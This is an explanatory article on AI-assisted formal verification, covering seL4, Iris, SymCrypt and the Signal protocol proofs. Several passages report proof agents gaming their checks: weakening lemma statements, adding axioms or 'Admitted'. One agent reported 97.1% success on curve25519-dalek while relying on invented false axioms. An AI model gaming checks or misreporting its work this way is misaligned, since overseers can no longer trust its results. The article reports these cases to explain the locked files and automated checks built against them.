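Finding the recoverable states is hard. For a pendulum that the controller must keep upright, Nesti and colleagues could calculate a region of such states from the equations of motion. They looked for a quantity, rather like energy, that always falls while the simple controller is running, so that the pendulum cannot leave a region where this quantity is below a fixed level. For a rover with a camera, they found it difficult to write equations covering every dangerous situation, so they set limits on speed and distance from obstacles by hand, which is sensible engineering but not a proof. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) deals with constructing such regions while the system runs.

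The monitor also has to determine the vehicle's state. Klein pointed out that a self-driving car need not identify an obstacle as an animal, debris or a child, as long as it detects that something is in the way. That makes safety easier to define, but if detection depends on a neural network, so does the guarantee. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the approach from control to perception. A very cautious monitor will often interrupt a controller that was doing nothing wrong.

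It is unclear what would correspond to landing for a language model that sends messages or changes software. Stopping the program does not recall a message it has already sent, and there are no equations of motion for calculating which states are recoverable. Klein said that simplex does not work for everything.

### Generating the proof with the code

All these designs leave a few components that need proof, such as the filter, the monitor and perhaps the file system. Cogent, the language from Heiser's group, can reduce the proof work for some of them.

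Cogent requires a program to use each reference to changeable memory exactly once, apart from some read-only uses. The program therefore cannot fail to release memory or release it twice, and two names cannot refer to the same changeable object. This lets the compiler treat a function that alters data in place as a mathematical function that returns a new value. Besides generating the C code and its proof, the compiler describes the program in Isabelle as a set of these mathematical functions, so people can reason about them instead of the C code.

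According to Trustworthy Systems' *Cogent*, people must still supply a specification of what the file system should do, the Cogent program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a C library of data structures with its own proofs. The library must also provide loops, because Cogent has none.

The two file-system operations mentioned earlier belong to BilbyFs, a file system for flash memory. `sync()` writes pending changes to flash, and `iget()` looks up a file's record. *COGENT* (Amani, Hixon and colleagues, 2016) breaks down the effort of verifying them, which included work on the code that converts data to and from its stored format.

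| Verified code | Lines | Person-months | Person-months per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | 850 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| `sync()` | 300 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| `iget()` | 200 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All BilbyFs proofs | 1,350 | 9.25 | 0.69 |
| seL4, in C | 8,700 | 144 | 1.65 |

The saving varied a lot. For `sync()`, the labour per line was only about a quarter lower than for seL4. Klein and colleagues claim an overall saving of a third to a half. They warn that completing the file system might reveal further invariants, which would require more work on even the two finished operations.

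The proof found six bugs in code that the developers had already tested. It assumed that a write to flash memory either succeeds completely or changes nothing, but a real device can fail halfway. At first the team also assumed that most of the C library was correct. *Overcoming Restraint* (2021) later supplied proofs for the library's arrays and loops.

A Cogent version of the Linux file system ext2 took twice as long as the C version in a test that creates and deletes many small files. The Cogent version of another file system, BilbyFs, ran within 5% of the speed of C on three of four everyday tasks and took 20% longer on the fourth, unpacking an archive.

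Cogent suits layered code whose parts share little data. A companion paper, also called *COGENT* (2016), says the language is not meant for tightly connected code such as microkernels, so it would not have helped with seL4. Even for BilbyFs, the compiler could not find the file system's invariants or prove that the program preserves them. People wrote those proofs by hand, about 13,000 lines for the 1,350 lines of Cogent.

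## Language models writing proofs for existing verified software

Language models can now write proofs like those for BilbyFs and seL4, and several studies from 2026 measured how often they succeed. In the usual test, researchers take a finished verification project, delete the proof of a lemma (an intermediate statement used to prove a larger theorem), and ask the model for a new proof.

### Propose, check, try again

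Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, explain the method with a lemma that needs no background: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A first attempt in Rocq might look like this:

```
Lemma swap : forall P Q : Prop, P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
Proof.
  intros P Q [HP HQ].
  split.
  - exact HP.
```

The command `intros` names the two assumptions, HP for P and HQ for Q. The command `split` divides the goal into two, first Q and then P. The last line gives HP as a proof of Q, so Rocq rejects it. A program around the model sends it the line that failed, the error message and the goal still open at that point, Q. With this information, the model can write `exact HQ` for the first goal and `exact HP` for the second, and Rocq accepts the proof.

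The wrong attempt wasted only a little computer time, which is Kleppmann's point about hallucinated proofs, and the accepted proof is as good as an expert's. This holds only if the checker is sound and the lemma is still the one people asked for. An agent that can edit the file could make it compile without proving the original lemma by weakening the statement, deleting the lemma, adding an axiom that assumes the result, or ending the proof with `Admitted`, Rocq's counterpart of Isabelle's `sorry`. Kan and colleagues therefore block such edits and check that the target lemma is present and unaltered. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares the statement before and after the agent's work.

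Lemmas about real software are harder mainly because proving them requires knowledge of the project. One seL4 lemma states that if no kernel object contains a dangling pointer, swapping two capabilities does not create one. The human proof has three steps: unfold the definition of the swap, apply seL4's own tactic (proof command) for reasoning about programs together with an earlier lemma about writing a capability, and finish the proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, when given this lemma, both misused the tactic and cited lemmas that do not exist, and that several rounds of error messages did not help.

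### From single steps to coding agents

Early systems predicted one proof step at a time and searched through the possible sequences. ASTactic (2019) proved 12.2% of about 13,000 Rocq theorems this way. Baldur (2023) used a language model to write a whole Isabelle proof at once and then repair it using the error message. Later systems could also look up relevant lemmas or divide a goal into smaller ones. Kan and colleagues compared eight such systems for Rocq, and the best proved 48% of the test theorems.

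Researchers had fixed the procedure in all these systems, whereas a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, chooses for itself which files to read, which lemma to try and when to start again. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the team behind F*, a programming language designed for proofs, dates the practical breakthrough to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside these agents. Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

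### Small models trained on seL4

Two of the seL4 studies used small models that a company could run on its own machines. Zhang et al. trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs. For each step, a language model had written an explanation of how it changes what remains to be proved. The resulting prover, AutoReal, writes a complete proof without consulting Isabelle along the way.

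The test covered all 660 theorems in ten seL4 theory files, one for each category of proof. AutoReal proved 341 of them, or 51.67%, with up to 256 attempts per theorem, and 37.12% with five attempts. Among the larger categories, it did worst on proofs about C code, proving 13 of 46.

These results depend on giving the model the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem. Finding those is a large part of a proof engineer's work. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it, while the untrained model proved six with it and one without. The 341 successful proofs were also short, averaging about two steps each (670 in total).

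He and colleagues trained their models to predict only the next proof step and used a search to build complete proofs. Their program keeps a tree of partial proofs. For each of the most promising ones, the model proposes 128 next steps and Isabelle tests them all. The program tries to repair rejected steps, for instance by replacing a nonexistent lemma with a similarly named one. It discards partial proofs that duplicate others or whose remaining goal has a counterexample, and ranks the rest by the probability the model assigned to their steps. If the search fails, the program passes the 16 best partial proofs to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that looks up relevant lemmas and calls automated solvers.

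The models learned from 26,081 seL4 theorems, and the researchers tested them on three further sets with 3,044 theorems in all.

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown a few example proofs | 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to write whole proofs | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% |
| Step-by-step search with Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4% |
| Step-by-step search with Mistral-7B | 77.6% |

The percentages leave out theorems that were no longer valid in the version of seL4 used. The study's counts of 2,167 proved and 692 unsolved theorems give 75.8% for the last row, close to the percentage shown. Since Mistral-7B appears in two rows, most of the gain must come from the search and the training on single steps. Neither would have been enough alone, and the same search with Mistral-7B proved no theorems without the training.

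He and colleagues also report that their system cuts the effort of writing proofs by 71.1% on average. They gave it the first part of each human proof, asked it to finish, and measured how much of the proof an expert would have had to write. This was a simulation in which no experts took part, and it assumes that an expert always begins with the right steps and that effort is proportional to the number of lines. The 71.1% figure also seems inconsistent with the main result, because if 77.6% of the theorems needed no human lines, the average saving should be at least 77.6%. Presumably the simulation ran under different settings.

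The theorems the system proved by itself account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Most of seL4's lemmas are short, but the work is mainly in the long ones. The system proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs run to more than ten lines.

He and colleagues logged 7.77 million steps that the model proposed for the 241 unsolved theorems in one of the test sets. About 70% caused an error, and in 61% of those errors the model had referred to something that did not exist, usually a lemma. In the other two sets, 96% of the failed searches got more than ten steps deep before the budget ran out.

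### Borrowing the shape of a proof

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model without training it. The system finds earlier seL4 proofs that passed through a goal similar to the current one and shows the model how those proofs continued, with the lemma names removed. A separate search supplies the names of available lemmas. The idea is that engineers often reuse a pattern of reasoning between theorems whose wording has little in common.

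Ahn and colleagues tested PROMISE on 223 seL4 theorems at three levels of difficulty. With the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it proved 77 of 100 at the first level, 36 of 100 at the second and 7 of 23 at the third. The best competing method, which looks up proofs by keywords, proved 57, 21 and 3, but the comparison is only approximate because Ahn and colleagues had to rebuild that method for Isabelle. The competing method did better in one setting, proving 35 second-level theorems to PROMISE's 33 when both used GPT-4.1. PROMISE also did worse with GPT-4.1 than with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed instructions limited the stronger model.

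### An ordinary coding agent on Rocq

Kan and colleagues acted fully on that suspicion by prescribing no method. In July 2026 they reported on Aria, which gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, running the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, and returns Rocq's errors for up to 30 retries. The agent had no access to the internet or to the projects' version histories, where it could have found the deleted proofs.

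The main target was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proving a single Iris lemma can take an expert days. RustBelt uses Iris to prove that parts of the Rust programming language's standard library are safe. The third project, reglang, covers the theory of regular languages. Iris-lean is an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean.

| Project | Lemmas proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries needed |
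|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt libraries | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| iris-lean, three files | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

An earlier specialised system, Rango, had proved barely one in eight of the reglang theorems. The Iris run took 380 hours of model time, averaging just over five minutes per lemma, and the hardest lemma took nearly five hours. Kan and colleagues paid a flat subscription, so they give no price per lemma.

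Aria used a much newer model than the systems it outperformed, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the freedom of a coding agent. Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of the agent and the model separately on 100 theorems drawn at random from open-source Rocq projects. With the same DeepSeek model, the specialised system PALM proved 65.6% of the theorems it could run on, given up to 40 attempts at each, while Claude Code succeeded in 85.7% of single attempts. The agent's freedom therefore helps a good deal, but so does a stronger model, since Claude Code's success rate fell to 24.2% with the weaker Qwen3.5-Flash.

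Zhou and colleagues' own system, RAIN, is a coding agent that gives the model better feedback by showing it the open goal at each error and reporting several errors at once. The benefit is mostly lower cost. With GPT-5.4, RAIN succeeded on 92.7% of theorems at an average of 52 cents per theorem, while Codex succeeded on 94.7% at 62 cents. With DeepSeek, RAIN cost 1.4 cents per theorem.

Long proofs remained difficult for RAIN with DeepSeek. Its success rate fell from 95.7% to 51.8% on the 11 theorems whose human proofs have more than 30 steps. This difficulty seems to depend on the model. Kan and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K2.6 often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, while Opus 4.7 completed proofs of more than 200 lines.

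### Did the models remember the proofs?

The proofs of seL4 and Iris have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. All three groups that examined this possibility report that most of the new proofs differ from the originals, including 93.55% of AutoReal's. One of He and colleagues' proofs replaces a single human-written line, which relied on specially prepared lemmas, with 29 steps that use none of them. But these differences are only weak evidence against memorization, because a model could have memorized which lemma matters and still write the proof differently.

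Leaving the test theorems out of the training data is not quite enough either, because large projects contain near-duplicates, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Ahn and colleagues illustrate their method with a lemma about calls to the kernel, for which PROMISE found another lemma that differs only in a technical detail of the state. The two human proofs are identical. An engineer would copy such a proof too, so this is legitimate help in daily work, but it is weak evidence of how a system would handle unfamiliar problems. He and colleagues' hardest test set avoids most of this problem by using three whole parts of seL4 that were absent from training. Their system still proved 69.8% of the theorems in that set.

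No Lean proofs of the iris-lean lemmas existed for a model to memorize, although Rocq proofs of the corresponding results did. Better evidence about the role of memorization comes from Parcas, a Rocq project first uploaded on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model that Zhou and colleagues used. Claude Code succeeded in 88.4% of its attempts on Parcas, slightly more than on the older projects. Opus 4.7 may still have relied on memory when it proved the Iris lemmas, but memory is clearly not necessary for results of this kind.

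### What filling in a lemma leaves out

In all these tests, people had already written the specification, found a true statement for each lemma, and arranged the lemmas so that each follows from earlier ones without too much trouble. The tests even supplied the invariants, which had been the most laborious part of seL4's proof. Engineers starting a new verification have none of this. When they guess at an invariant and fail to prove it, they have to work out whether the proof, the invariant or the program is wrong.

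He and colleagues' data include a small example of the harder problem. In 23 of the 241 failures they examined, the search reached a goal with a genuine counterexample, probably because the benchmark's makers had dropped an assumption when they extracted the theorem. Further attempts could not have succeeded, and the right response would have been to change the statement.

Models complete many more proof tasks when they have supporting theorems to use, but people may not have to write all of those theorems. In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written supporting theorems from a set of large Lean projects, and three models then completed 56.3% of the tasks on average. The average rose to 77.0% when the models could use supporting theorems that an automated system had built from other solved tasks. One of the models, GLM 5.2, reached 81.0% with the automatic library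 and 84.0% with the original human one.

In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), general coding agents that had done well on proofs about single functions solved at most three of 43 repository-scale tasks when working unaided. CoCo-Prover, a system that maintains a lasting structure for the proof as it works, solved up to 26.

The studies apply most directly to maintaining existing proofs. Adding the bundled system call to seL4 required a week of proof work, and an agent could plausibly have done much of it. An agent would have been less help with adding reply capabilities, which broke old invariants and so required new statements as well as new proofs.

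### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. He argued that for most systems a proof costs more than the bugs it would remove, but that much cheaper proofs would be worthwhile for many more programs. He also argued that AI-generated code creates a new reason to pay for proofs, since a proof could replace human review. He thought an expert still had to guide the proof writing, but expected full automation within a few years. Seven months later, Kan and colleagues had fully automated the proof of lemmas under existing specifications.

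By a rough calculation, proofs now cost far less to write. The dataset from He and colleagues contains 29,125 seL4 theorems. At Codex's 62 cents each, proving them all would cost about $18,000, whereas the kernel cost about $3 million at seL4's $362 per line. The true figure would be higher, since the 62 cents is an average for theorems that the agents could solve, mostly short ones in Rocq. Even at a hundred times the price per theorem, the total would be below the cost of the original project, which also had to pay for the design, the specifications and the invariants. These now make up most of the cost. Kleppmann says less about invariants than about specifications, which he expects to be far quicker to write than proofs were. That is true of seL4, where the specifications took half a person-year.

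Cheaper proofs do not change another part of Kleppmann's premise, that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. A developer who does not pay for bugs has little reason to pay even a small sum to remove them, unless customers or regulators insist.

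## Cryptographic code in SymCrypt and Signal: proofs written by teams of agents

In the tests on seL4 and Iris, language models received finished lemmas with the invariants already in place. In 2026 several groups had agents supply the invariants as well, this time for cryptographic code. AI systems depend on such code to protect stored data and messages. A single wrong digit can break it, and a public standard often specifies exactly what it should compute.

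SymCrypt is Microsoft's cryptographic library, used in Windows and Azure Linux. Most of it is in C and assembly, but its developers are gradually moving it to Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verify this Rust code as the engineers wrote it. The seL4 team, by contrast, could change the kernel whenever that made the proof easier, and Klein had warned that verifying existing code takes significantly more effort.

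### From the standard to a specification

ML-KEM is an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a key that should stay secret even from an attacker with a quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST published it as the standard FIPS 203. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials with 256 coefficients and does all its arithmetic modulo the prime 3329. To multiply quickly, it first applies the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform.

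The standard gives the NTT in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. Three nested loops go through pairs of coefficients (*a*, *b*) and replace each pair with (*a* + *zb*, *a* − *zb*), where *z* is a power of 17 that changes during the loops. The Lean specification copies this almost symbol for symbol, so that a cryptographer can compare the two line by line. When a neater formulation exists, the team keeps the standard's version in the specification and proves separately that the neater one is equivalent.

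The specification also runs as a program, though slowly, so the team tests it on official examples of inputs and outputs. They proved that multiplying polynomials transformed by the specification, then transforming back, gives the right product, which is the property that makes the NTT useful. A copying error that a reader missed would probably show up in one of these two checks.

### From Rust to Lean

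The Rust function for the NTT receives a reference to an array of 256 numbers and changes the array in place. Reasoning about such code in C takes a lot of work, because another pointer may refer to the same memory. Rust's compiler allows a program to change data through a reference only while no other reference to that data is in use. A tool called Aeneas relies on this rule, much as Cogent's compiler relies on a similar one. A companion tool, Charon, first extracts the code from the Rust compiler in an intermediate form. Aeneas then translates a function that changes an array into a Lean function that takes an array and returns a new one.

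A small function, simplified from ML-KEM, shows what the translation does. It replaces *x* with its remainder modulo 3329:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let k = (*x * 1290168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - k * 3329;
}
```

The number 1290168 is 2^32 / 3329, rounded up, and the shift by 32 places divides by 2^32. So `k` is *x* / 3329, rounded down, and the program avoids a slow division. If *x* is 5,000, then `k` is 1 and the result is 1,671. Aeneas turns this into roughly the following Lean code:

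```
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let a ← x * 1290168
  let k ← a >>> 32
  let b ← k * 3329
  x - b
```

A Rust program can panic (stop with an error) if a number becomes too large for 64 bits or falls below zero. The type `Result` allows for this by letting the function return either a number or a failure. Each arrow marks a step that might fail.

The theorem about `reduce` is that if *x* is less than 2 × 3329, the function succeeds and returns the remainder of *x* modulo 3329. Some such limit is necessary because at *x* = 2,173,836, the rounding in 1290168 makes `k` one too large, and the subtraction falls below zero. An attempt to prove the theorem without a limit would get stuck at that subtraction.

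The proof is two lines long. The first command, `step*`, goes through the function and applies a known fact about each operation, such as that a multiplication succeeds if the product fits in 64 bits. This leaves three arithmetic facts to prove: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not fall below zero, and the result is the right remainder. A second command proves all three. Proofs about functions that call `reduce` can then use the theorem instead of analyzing the code of `reduce` again.

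Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* gives the corresponding theorem for the NTT. If the array represents a valid polynomial, the Rust function finishes without panicking and returns an array that represents the specification's result. This proof is much harder, partly because SymCrypt has versions of the inner loop for different processors, with special instructions that handle several coefficients at once. Charon runs the Rust compiler once for each type of processor and merges the results, so the choice between versions becomes an ordinary `if` in Lean, and a single proof has to cover every branch.

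### What the agents may change

The team began without AI, and verifying the NTT layer took about six months. Agents now write the proofs, in campaigns with four stages:

1. Turn the standard into a Lean specification.
2. Survey the Rust code, its tests and its translation into Lean.
3. State a theorem for every Rust function, with all the loop invariants, and leave the proofs blank.
4. Fill in the proofs, many of them in parallel.

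The third stage reduces the risk that an agent will be far into one proof when it finds that the theorem about another function lacks a condition. This stage ends with a review of the main theorems, which are about the functions that other programs call. While filling in the proofs, agents may not edit the specifications, the axioms or the Rust code. An agent that finds an apparent error in any of these must report it, and a person must explicitly approve any change. Every stage also ends with reviews by people and by independent agents.

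People still have to read the specifications, axioms and main theorems, but not the invariants or lemmas, because Lean would reject a proof that relied on a false one. Invariants took most of the work in seL4's proofs, so having agents find them saves more work than only having agents prove lemmas they are given. Ho and colleagues still consider careful review essential, because models sometimes try to weaken a goal or add an unsound assumption.

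Some of the proofs need nontrivial mathematics. ML-KEM fills an array with numbers from the output of a hash function, keeping only those below 3329, and the code doesn't limit how long this may take. The cryptographers Manuel Barbosa and Peter Schwabe had found an argument that this process always ends. The core of the hash function permutes a finite set of states, so applying it repeatedly must eventually bring back the starting state. That state contains a long run of zeros, which are below 3329, so after a few such returns the array is full. An agent turned this argument into a 1,400-line Lean proof in less than an hour.

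### Size, price and bugs

| SymCrypt verification | Lines |
|---|---|
| Text of the published standards | 25,729 |
| Core specifications in Lean, with axioms for processor instructions | 2,827 |
| Rust code, including models of processor instructions | 16,680 |
| Proofs | 124,777 |
| All Lean code, including what Aeneas generated | 237,160 |

Ho and colleagues estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust, compared with $362 per line of C for seL4. Their figure covers the cost of the agents but seems to leave out the salaries of the experts who built the tools, designed the specifications and reviewed the theorems. The team does not estimate how much labour the agents saved. An agent now takes about a week to write, specify and verify an additional algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing the work. AI does not account for the whole improvement over the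 original six months, because Aeneas and its Lean libraries also improved.

On seven proofs that would each take a person hours, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8 and was the only one of three models to complete each proof in a single session.

The proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 cover code that Microsoft already uses in test builds of Windows. Several other algorithms are still experimental. Unlike the Cogent file systems, the verified code is often faster than the C it replaces. It is 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast for ML-KEM's main operations, but up to 40% slower for SHA-2, an older hash function.

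The most serious bug was in FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. One of its functions compares two arrays and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines the differences into one 16-bit number *d*, which is 0 only if the arrays are equal. It then subtracts 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifts the result right by 8 places and keeps the last 8 bits. If *d* is 0, the subtraction wraps round to a number whose bits are all ones, and the function returns 255. But if *d* is 65,535, shifting 65,534 by 8 places also gives 255, so the function reports that two different arrays are equal. The shift should have been 16 places. The mistake could make the program return a value that depends on a secret. After the correction, Aeneas's commands proved the function correct automatically.

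The team also found two bugs. One produced a few wrong bytes in SHA-3's output, and the other was an incorrect bound in a check inside ML-KEM. Other people had found both independently, one by testing and the other in an audit, so both could be found without a proof.

The theorems rely on the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas. They also rely on Lean's checker, in which researchers have found errors, and on axioms for a few library functions and processor instructions. The theorems do not cover timing. The programmers tried to make the code take the same time whatever the secret is, and SymCrypt's developers test the compiled program for leaks.

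Aeneas has also been used outside Microsoft. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) combined it with two commercial AI provers to verify other production cryptography.

### Invented axioms, and a half-day proof

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that accidentally showed why agents need locked files. The experiment used curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. Programmers annotate the Rust functions with specifications in a tool called Verus, and the solver Z3 tries to prove that the functions meet them. The team deleted the proofs from an existing verification, which left 1,178 gaps, and told a coding agent to fill them.

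After running for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported that 97.1% of the work was complete. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false for some inputs. One axiom amounted to the claim that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

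The prompt had forbidden both, but no program enforced those rules. A program did enforce the rule against changing the specification under proof, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then automated the other rules in their system, CryptoProver. Its eight checks reject, among other things, new axioms, edits to frozen files and attempts to recover the original proofs from the version history. The model had been able to write honest proofs all along. In a fresh session, it proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

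In the main experiment, CryptoProver verified the library with Claude Fable 5 in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's original verification had taken three people five months. Commentators could easily read this as half a day against five months for the same job, but the agent started with much more:

- people supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, which state what each function requires and guarantees;
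- they supplied the vocabulary for writing specifications and a library of trusted facts, including 48 axioms;
- they chose the order in which the agent should tackle the modules.

The agent wrote the specifications of the internal functions and the proofs connecting them to the contracts. Sun and colleagues say the two durations are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time, nobody recorded the hours worked, and the group had developed CryptoProver on this same library. They did not measure the labour saved but still expect it to be large, which seems right. Some members of the group, including Sun, are affiliated with &Truth, the verification startup mentioned earlier.

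The checks seem to have mattered more than a bigger budget. Without them and the rest of CryptoProver's machinery, a run with the same model cost $1,117 and reported success with five compiler errors and two failed proofs remaining. However, this was a single run. With a different model, CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no earlier proof. After people had written the specification, the verification took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

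Sun and colleagues proved that a library computes the right results, but they did not verify the Signal protocol. Correct results are necessary for Signal's security but far from sufficient. An app could do all its arithmetic correctly and still send a key to the wrong person.

### Signal Shot and AlphaProof Code

The Beneficial AI Foundation, which produced the original verification of curve25519-dalek, is a partner in Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and code. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, calls it a "public moonshot". In Tegmark's slides, the planned first stage is to state and prove the security of the abstract protocols. For the code, de Moura plans to translate Signal's Rust with Aeneas and prove the translation correct, as in SymCrypt.

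On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof that went further, from the protocol down to compiled code. Previous verification of parts of Signal's code made the analysis faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report in Ars Technica. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced the proof. An agent helps people write specifications, and a team of other agents then looks for proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it against the specification that people approved.

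### A model of the processor

The theorems concern AArch64 machine code, the instructions that 64-bit ARM processors run. Stating them required a mathematical description of the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first drafted Lean definitions of the instructions, the registers and memory, and how Linux runs a program and responds to its requests. Such definitions let one treat a compiled file as a list of numbers and prove what happens when a processor executes it step by step.

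On an ARM processor, for example, the instruction `add w0, w0, w1` adds two 32-bit numbers and discards whatever does not fit in 32 bits. The overflow that made the data gate useless would therefore be part of the instruction's definition. But if the processor model defined an instruction incorrectly, a false theorem could become provable, so the model is part of the trusted base.

### What it means for Signal to be secure

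A conversation on Signal begins with a handshake called PQXDH, which gives two people a shared secret even if one of them is offline. A second mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps replacing the encryption keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four kinds of property:

- handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the secret from the handshake;
- authentication: messages come from the person they appear to come from;
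- forward secrecy: stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages;
- post-compromise security: after a temporary theft of keys, later messages become secret again.

Some of the proofs are symbolic, meaning they assume that only someone with the right key can read an encrypted message. An attacker may intercept, copy and recombine messages but can't break the encryption. Other proofs are computational, meaning they represent messages as strings of bits and allow the attacker any feasible computation. These proofs show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the cryptographic methods it uses.

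EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. The guarantee against a future quantum attacker is a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy, which is weaker evidence because it assumes that the underlying cryptographic primitives are unbreakable.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware attributes 1.2 million of these to reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to showing that the machine code behaves as specified. The summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives only "over three million lines". As with seL4's integrity proof, the security argument is much shorter than the proof that the code matches the specification.

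### Four weeks, and how much people had to read

The project took four weeks. That is calendar time, and Google has not disclosed the cost.

The proofs depend on specifications and a processor model, about 26,000 lines in total, that people have to trust without a proof. This is about three times the length of seL4's C code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the finished work and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. If "codebase" means the 6.5 million lines of Lean, that is about 65,000 lines, which is still a lot to read in four weeks.

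A careful reviewer may still overlook a specification so weak that even faulty code satisfies it. To test for this, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed, each in a separate copy of the program. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a looser account from WIRED, in which the older versions "could not be formally verified". A failure to verify the code would have been much weaker evidence, since agents sometimes fail to prove things that are true. The team knew about both bugs beforehand, so the test reveals little about what other mistakes the specifications might allow. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

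### What the Signal proof leaves out

The verified file is a small command-line test program that contains Signal's unmodified library, libsignal, and uses it for one-to-one conversations. The proof covers only part of the library and excludes key generation. It also excludes the rest of the app, which could copy a message before encrypting it. The test program ran on a model of Linux, so ETV Bharat overstates the result when it describes the proof as reaching "the exact code running on devices". Libnanews notes that the result does not certify every Signal app, phone or configuration.

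The team did not verify the program's low-level cryptographic functions here either. It assumed that they meet contracts, for example that an encryption function writes the correct output to the right place in memory. Proofs about the functions' code could replace this assumption. The team also assumed that attackers cannot feasibly break the encryption method itself, as cryptographers do for practically every method in use.

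Some such proofs already exist. Ho and colleagues mention that Signal uses libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, and Sun and colleagues have verified curve25519-dalek. Neither proof can be used directly in DeepMind's. Sun's theorem, for instance, is a Verus theorem about Rust source code, but the missing contract is a Lean statement about ARM instructions. Someone would have to translate the theorem into Lean and then prove that it still holds after compilation.

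### Source code or machine code?

A proof about machine code does not depend on the compiler being correct. Leip (2026) adds in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that such proofs can cover programs written in any language, including hand-written assembly. Leip's group has proved how a complete Linux program behaves on an x86 processor, the type found in many servers, and believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The group also says x86 instructions are notably harder to model than those of simpler instruction sets, such as RISC-V.

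A machine-code theorem, however, holds for only one compiled file. A new release, or even the same source code compiled with a newer compiler, produces a different file, and the proof then needs repair. SymCrypt's source-level proofs cover both x86 and ARM and remain valid after a change of compiler, provided the new compiler is correct. They also stay close to code that engineers recognise. Microsoft's dashboards show programmers what the theorems guarantee and under which conditions. If a proof breaks after programmers change the code, either the proof needs an update or they have introduced an error.

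When people had to write the proofs, they had little choice but to work from source code, because machine code is tedious to reason about. Even the seL4 team verified machine code only by way of C. Agents make it feasible to verify machine code directly, at least for a program of this size. For code that changes every week, verifying the source still looks more practical, unless repairing millions of lines of proof takes very little effort.

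### The specifications become the main cost

Chaudhuri and colleagues, quoted by Tom's Hardware, write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". On seL4, specifications had been a tiny part of the work. They do not necessarily take more work now, but proofs take so much less that specifications take up most of the effort, as Kleppmann had expected. Ho and colleagues also find that people now focus on the specifications, the main theorems and the tools. Sun and colleagues call writing the requirements the last major human task.

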